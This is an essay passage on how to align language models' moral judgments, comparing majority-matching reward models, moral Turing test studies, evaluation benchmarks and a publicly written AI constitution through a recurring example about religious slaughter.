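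These views lead to different verdicts on acts that most people condemn and a minority defends for religious reasons. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is wrong for his cousin, a butcher, to kill sheep without stunning them because his religion forbids stunning. Reply A says it is wrong, because the sheep suffer longer than they have to. Reply B says it isn't, because the butcher works carefully and people should be free to follow their religion's food rules. Suppose also that the butcher's religious community makes up 4% of the country's adults. If 5% of its members and 90% of other adults consider the slaughter wrong, about 87% of all adults condemn it.

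### Following what people judge

The case for imitation starts from the view that developers shouldn't be the only ones to choose how their models behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing consensus on this, and counts a model as aligned with public input if its "actual behavior is consistent with a public's preferences for its behavior". It also cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair, rather than for the true moral theory. Philosophers haven't agreed on a true theory, so a developer who overrules the public is probably following their own opinion.

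If people prefer the reply that matches their own verdict on the butcher, the reward gap in favour of Reply A is ln(0.87 / 0.13), or about 1.9. With a penalty as light as the one Lee and colleagues used, a model trained to convergence would practically always condemn him, even when the user belongs to his community. But if the developer surveyed only that community, the model would practically always defend him. The answer here depends on which public the developer chooses, and that choice can't be made by survey. Huang and colleagues accept this and say developers have to define the relevant public explicitly.

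Their definition also concerns what people want from a model, which may differ from what they think of an act. Some of the 87% might prefer a chatbot that explains both sides to one that lectures the user about his cousin. A developer who takes this definition seriously should therefore ask people about a model's replies, because ratings of acts, like those that Dillion and colleagues collected in 2023, don't measure what people want from a model.

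A more basic objection is that most people can be wrong. In the 1950s, polls found that most Americans disapproved of marriages between black and white people. A model judged only on how well it imitated this opinion could have had a perfect score while advising many couples not to marry. Defenders of imitation can fairly reply that a panel of experts from the same decade might not have done much better, but the majority would still have been wrong.

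### Reasoning better than the average person

*Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares moral judgment with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so nobody would call it good at mathematics. By the same reasoning, the fact that a model like Delphi predicts common moral intuitions well does not show that it can reason about ethics.

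The comparison with mathematics shows that predicting people's answers is different from answering well. It is less helpful to a developer deciding which verdicts to reward, because a moral philosopher can usually only argue that a popular answer is wrong, not prove it as a mathematician can.

Still, an argument can improve on a popular verdict. Many of the people who condemn the butcher probably eat meat from animals that suffered for months on factory farms. A good reply could point out that they apply a stricter standard to a minority's practice than to their own. It could also conclude that both practices are wrong, even though few people on either side would like that answer.

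Developers might turn to experts to decide which arguments are good. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early attempt, MedEthEx, which learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. MedEthEx needed one answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and it could at best predict its trainer's verdicts. An expert's judgment may well be better than the average person's, but a model trained this way still imitates someone, and ethicists disagree about general principles as well as cases.

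### Moral Turing tests

Supporters of a judge that improves on people can point to experiments in which people preferred a model's moral reasoning to a person's. In 2000, Allen and colleagues proposed a Moral Turing Test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its moral statements from a human's. A machine could fail this test by sounding better than a person, so they added a comparative version, which it passes if people judge its answers to be at least as good as a person's.

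In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both versions with 286 American adults. The human answers came from 68 students in an introductory philosophy course, who explained why ten acts were or weren't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers favoured the students by pairing the best student answer for each act with GPT-4's first answer.

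Participants then compared the answers in each pair on ten qualities, without knowing that a model had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's answers significantly better on seven, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness. When asked which answer they agreed with more, participants chose GPT-4's in about two more of the ten pairs, on average, than they chose the student's. GPT-4's lead was about three pairs for intelligence and one for virtue, and it had no lead for compassion.

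When the researchers told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, 80% of them identified the chatbot's answer more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, though it passed the comparative one.

Dillion and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a harder test by comparing its advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. Scientific American reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised treating such findings skeptically because the column's questions are so difficult.

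Both studies measure approval by ordinary people. Anyone who thinks a judge should sometimes overrule them can't easily rely on this evidence, because people who can be wrong about the butcher can also misjudge which of two essays on him contains the better argument.

### Whether style drives the ratings

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues in *Scientific Reports*, claims that LLMs seem morally superior because of their writing style. If that is right, people were rewarding polished prose rather than better moral thinking.

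Some of Aharoni and colleagues' results fit this explanation. GPT-4's answers were about 25% longer than the students', even though the researchers had told it to be brief. When participants later explained how the answers differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. We would also expect GPT-4 to have a large lead for intelligence and a small one for virtue if fluent writing impressed people. But participants gave these explanations only after learning that a chatbot was involved, and Aharoni and colleagues point out that style and content are hard to separate, since readers use a writer's words to judge the thought behind them.

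Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, tested style more directly. Thirty people and two old OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, gave verdicts and short justifications for 60 scenarios. Another 153 people rated whether they agreed with each answer and guessed whether a person or a model had written it. These raters agreed more with the models than with the humans in "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, but more with the humans in scenarios without moral stakes.

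The researchers then had GPT-3.5 rewrite text-davinci-002's answers to be shorter and to include typos. A new group of 77 people showed no preference for the rewritten answers in personal dilemmas. This is some evidence that style had produced the preference for the original answers, although that preference had not been statistically significant either. Neither length nor typos predicted whether people agreed with an answer, though both influenced their guesses about its author. The evidence that style drives approval is therefore mixed.

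The models' verdicts may explain part of the preference. Text-davinci-003 approved of the harmful act in personal dilemmas less often than people did, and raters tended to disagree with justifications that weighed up lives. As in the earlier example with two parties, always giving the majority's answer matches more people than copying a randomly chosen person's answer. A model that did this could therefore be a popular adviser and beat people in a moral Turing test without reasoning better than anyone. It would still be a poor simulation of a population, because its answers would vary too little.

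Garcia and colleagues also found that people agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, whether or not an AI had written them. This bias probably matters little for preference data, where raters know a model wrote both replies.

A developer who trains a model on such ratings can't tell whether it is learning to give better advice or to write more persuasively. To separate the two, the developer would need raters to compare good and bad arguments written in the same style, for example by the same writer.

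### Why matching verdicts is a weak test

If neither approval nor agreement with people proves that a judge reasons well, developers need another test. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Fifty-two compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' or experts' answers. Only ten checked whether a verdict was reasonable even if it didn't match the reference.

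One of their objections is that researchers pick out most of the morally relevant facts before the test begins. A typical scenario contains a few sentences, nearly all of them morally relevant. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. A real user might mention the sheep halfway through a long message about his cousin's business plan, and a competent adviser would have to notice that it raises a moral question. By their count, at most one of the 69 papers tested whether a model can do this, and only three tested whether it can tell that it needs more information.

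They also argue that where reasonable people disagree, a researcher can't turn many people's judgments into one correct answer without choosing a method for combining them. Different methods give different answers, and the result can be inconsistent even if every individual is consistent. In the butcher's case, for example, suppose three people agree that the slaughter is acceptable only if religious food rules deserve protection and the method causes no extra suffering.

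| | Food rules deserve protection | No extra suffering | Slaughter is acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| David | Yes | No | No |
| Emma | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If a model learned the majority's answer to each question, its answers would be that food rules deserve protection, that the method causes no extra suffering, and that the slaughter is nevertheless wrong. None of the three people holds this combination of views, but a test that compares each verdict with the majority's would give the model a perfect score.

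Snoswell and colleagues would instead expect a model to be reasonable, as people in a diverse society expect of each other. On their account, a reasonable judge reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. The stated reasons should also be the ones that actually produced the verdict. None of the 69 papers tested whether they were, although 33 asked models to justify their answers.

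Snoswell and colleagues propose using this standard for training as well. Researchers would collect examples of good moral reasoning from several ethical theories, train a model to recognise it, and use that model's scores in reinforcement learning. For the butcher, Reply A would lose points for a false claim about how long the sheep suffers, and Reply B would lose points for treating religious freedom as decisive without considering the animal. If both replies were well argued, their rewards should be nearly equal, even though 87% of people prefer one verdict. Users or communities could also steer a model within reasonable bounds, so it could help the user think through the question from within his own religion.

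This seems a better aim for contested questions than matching the majority. But someone has to decide what counts as an acceptable range. If the general public decides, it may put the butcher's defence outside the range. If a few philosophers decide, the developer has the same problem as the makers of MedEthEx. A judge that scores reasoning could also reward fluent prose, as people may have done with GPT-4.

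A model could avoid some of these problems by giving fewer verdicts. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes a view that such systems should help people reflect rather than act as moral authorities. Such a chatbot might ask the user what troubles him about the slaughter and what his cousin would say in reply. But a developer who trains a model to answer this way has still decided that it should not simply give the majority's verdict.

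### Why a prediction can't take part

Agnew and colleagues reviewed sixteen proposals to replace human participants. Eight gave more diverse data as a reason, and six gave protecting participants from harm. Agnew and colleagues argue that replacement still conflicts with three purposes of working with people: representing participants' interests, giving them some power in development, and helping researchers understand them through direct contact.

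The butcher's community shows what each purpose requires beyond an accurate prediction. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 95% of its members would defend the slaughter. Unlike a simulated member, a real one has a stake in what the chatbot later tells people about her religion, so she has good reason to press for a fair description. She could also reject the developer's question and ask why the survey covers her community's meat but not factory farming. In conversation, she might explain that she would accept a form of stunning from which the animal could recover, an option that neither reply mentions. The developer might not learn this even if a model predicted her answer to the original question perfectly.

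Consent matters here too. A real member can withhold her answers, but a developer who simulates her doesn't need her permission.

Similarly, an election poll that predicted every vote correctly would not entitle the predicted winner to take office, because voters are supposed to make the decision and not just have opinions about it. The comparison is imperfect because people don't elect chatbots. But a model that gives moral advice to a large share of a country has some influence over how the country's minorities are seen, so it is reasonable for them to want more than an accurate forecast of their views.

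A weakness of this argument is that paid raters aren't participants in this sense either. They usually answer a developer's questions and have no say in what happens next. They may also include no one from the butcher's community. If a developer recruited 32 raters at random, as many as the PersonaJudge study had, there would be a 27% chance that none belonged to a community that makes up 4% of the population. Replacing such raters with a model would therefore take little influence away from the butcher's community. The argument counts against the usual way of collecting human feedback almost as much as against simulated judges.

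Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, identifies six fallacies behind proposals to replace people with models. Three concern what models are. Researchers may mistake predicting text for human intelligence, treat a match with human answers as an explanation of how people think, or attribute a mind to a model. The other three bear directly on simulated judges:

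- Researchers may assume that a model represents the average human. Developers train models to be more accurate and helpful than the average person, on text that over-represents young, Western and outspoken people.
- They may treat an identity as if it fixed a person's opinions. A prompt that gives only the butcher's religion invites the model to defend the slaughter every time, although 5% of the community's members consider it wrong. This is one way that simulations flatten groups. Lin recommends personas with more context, such as a person's work and interests.
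- They may use model answers as a substitute for human evidence, although only human data can show whether the answers apply to people.

Lin adds that a model's training data describe the past, so a simulation can miss a change of opinion. For instance, the butcher's community might come to accept stunning while its simulated members still rejected it. If developers then train new models on simulated answers, old opinions and errors can persist from one model to the next.

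Better models could weaken some of these objections. The published version of Lin's paper, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, distinguishes technical limits, which engineers can address, from conceptual ones. The objection from participation doesn't depend on a model's accuracy, so improving the simulation wouldn't answer it.

### A constitution written by the public

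Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, tried to involve people in training a model without asking them to label every reply. They had members of the public write and vote on principles for a constitution, then used those principles to train the model with Constitutional AI.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and each participant had to vote on at least 30, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each.

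The researchers made many of the decisions themselves. They excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because trial runs without this filter had produced poor data. A religious community that avoids such technology would have had few members in the sample. They also removed duplicate, hateful, irrelevant and unclear statements, which left 275. They then selected the most widely supported statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

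To measure support, they didn't simply count votes. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, about two thirds in one and one third in the other. The score for each statement was

> the share of the first group that agrees × the share of the second group that agrees

so a statement needed support from both groups to score well. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was about 0.72. Huang and colleagues chose this measure to guard against a tyranny of the majority.

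They then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, such as age and gender. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer. These results suggest that public input didn't make the model less capable, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely it follows the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely such a model follows any specific principle.

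Caputo objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula was meant to prevent this, but whether it does depends on how the software groups people. Suppose someone proposes that the AI should call slaughter without stunning wrong, and people vote according to their own judgment of the act. If the butcher's community forms one of the two groups, the score is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the rule fails. But the software groups people by their votes on all proposals, most of which are unrelated to slaughter. If 4% of each group belongs to the community, 86.6% of each group agrees, and the score is 0.866 × 0.866 = 0.75. The rule then enters the constitution, although 95% of the community it concerns opposes it.

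Everyone might support a vaguer rule, such as one requiring the AI to respect religious traditions. The judge model would then have to decide whether Reply A or Reply B shows more respect, and the people who wrote the rule would have no part in that decision.
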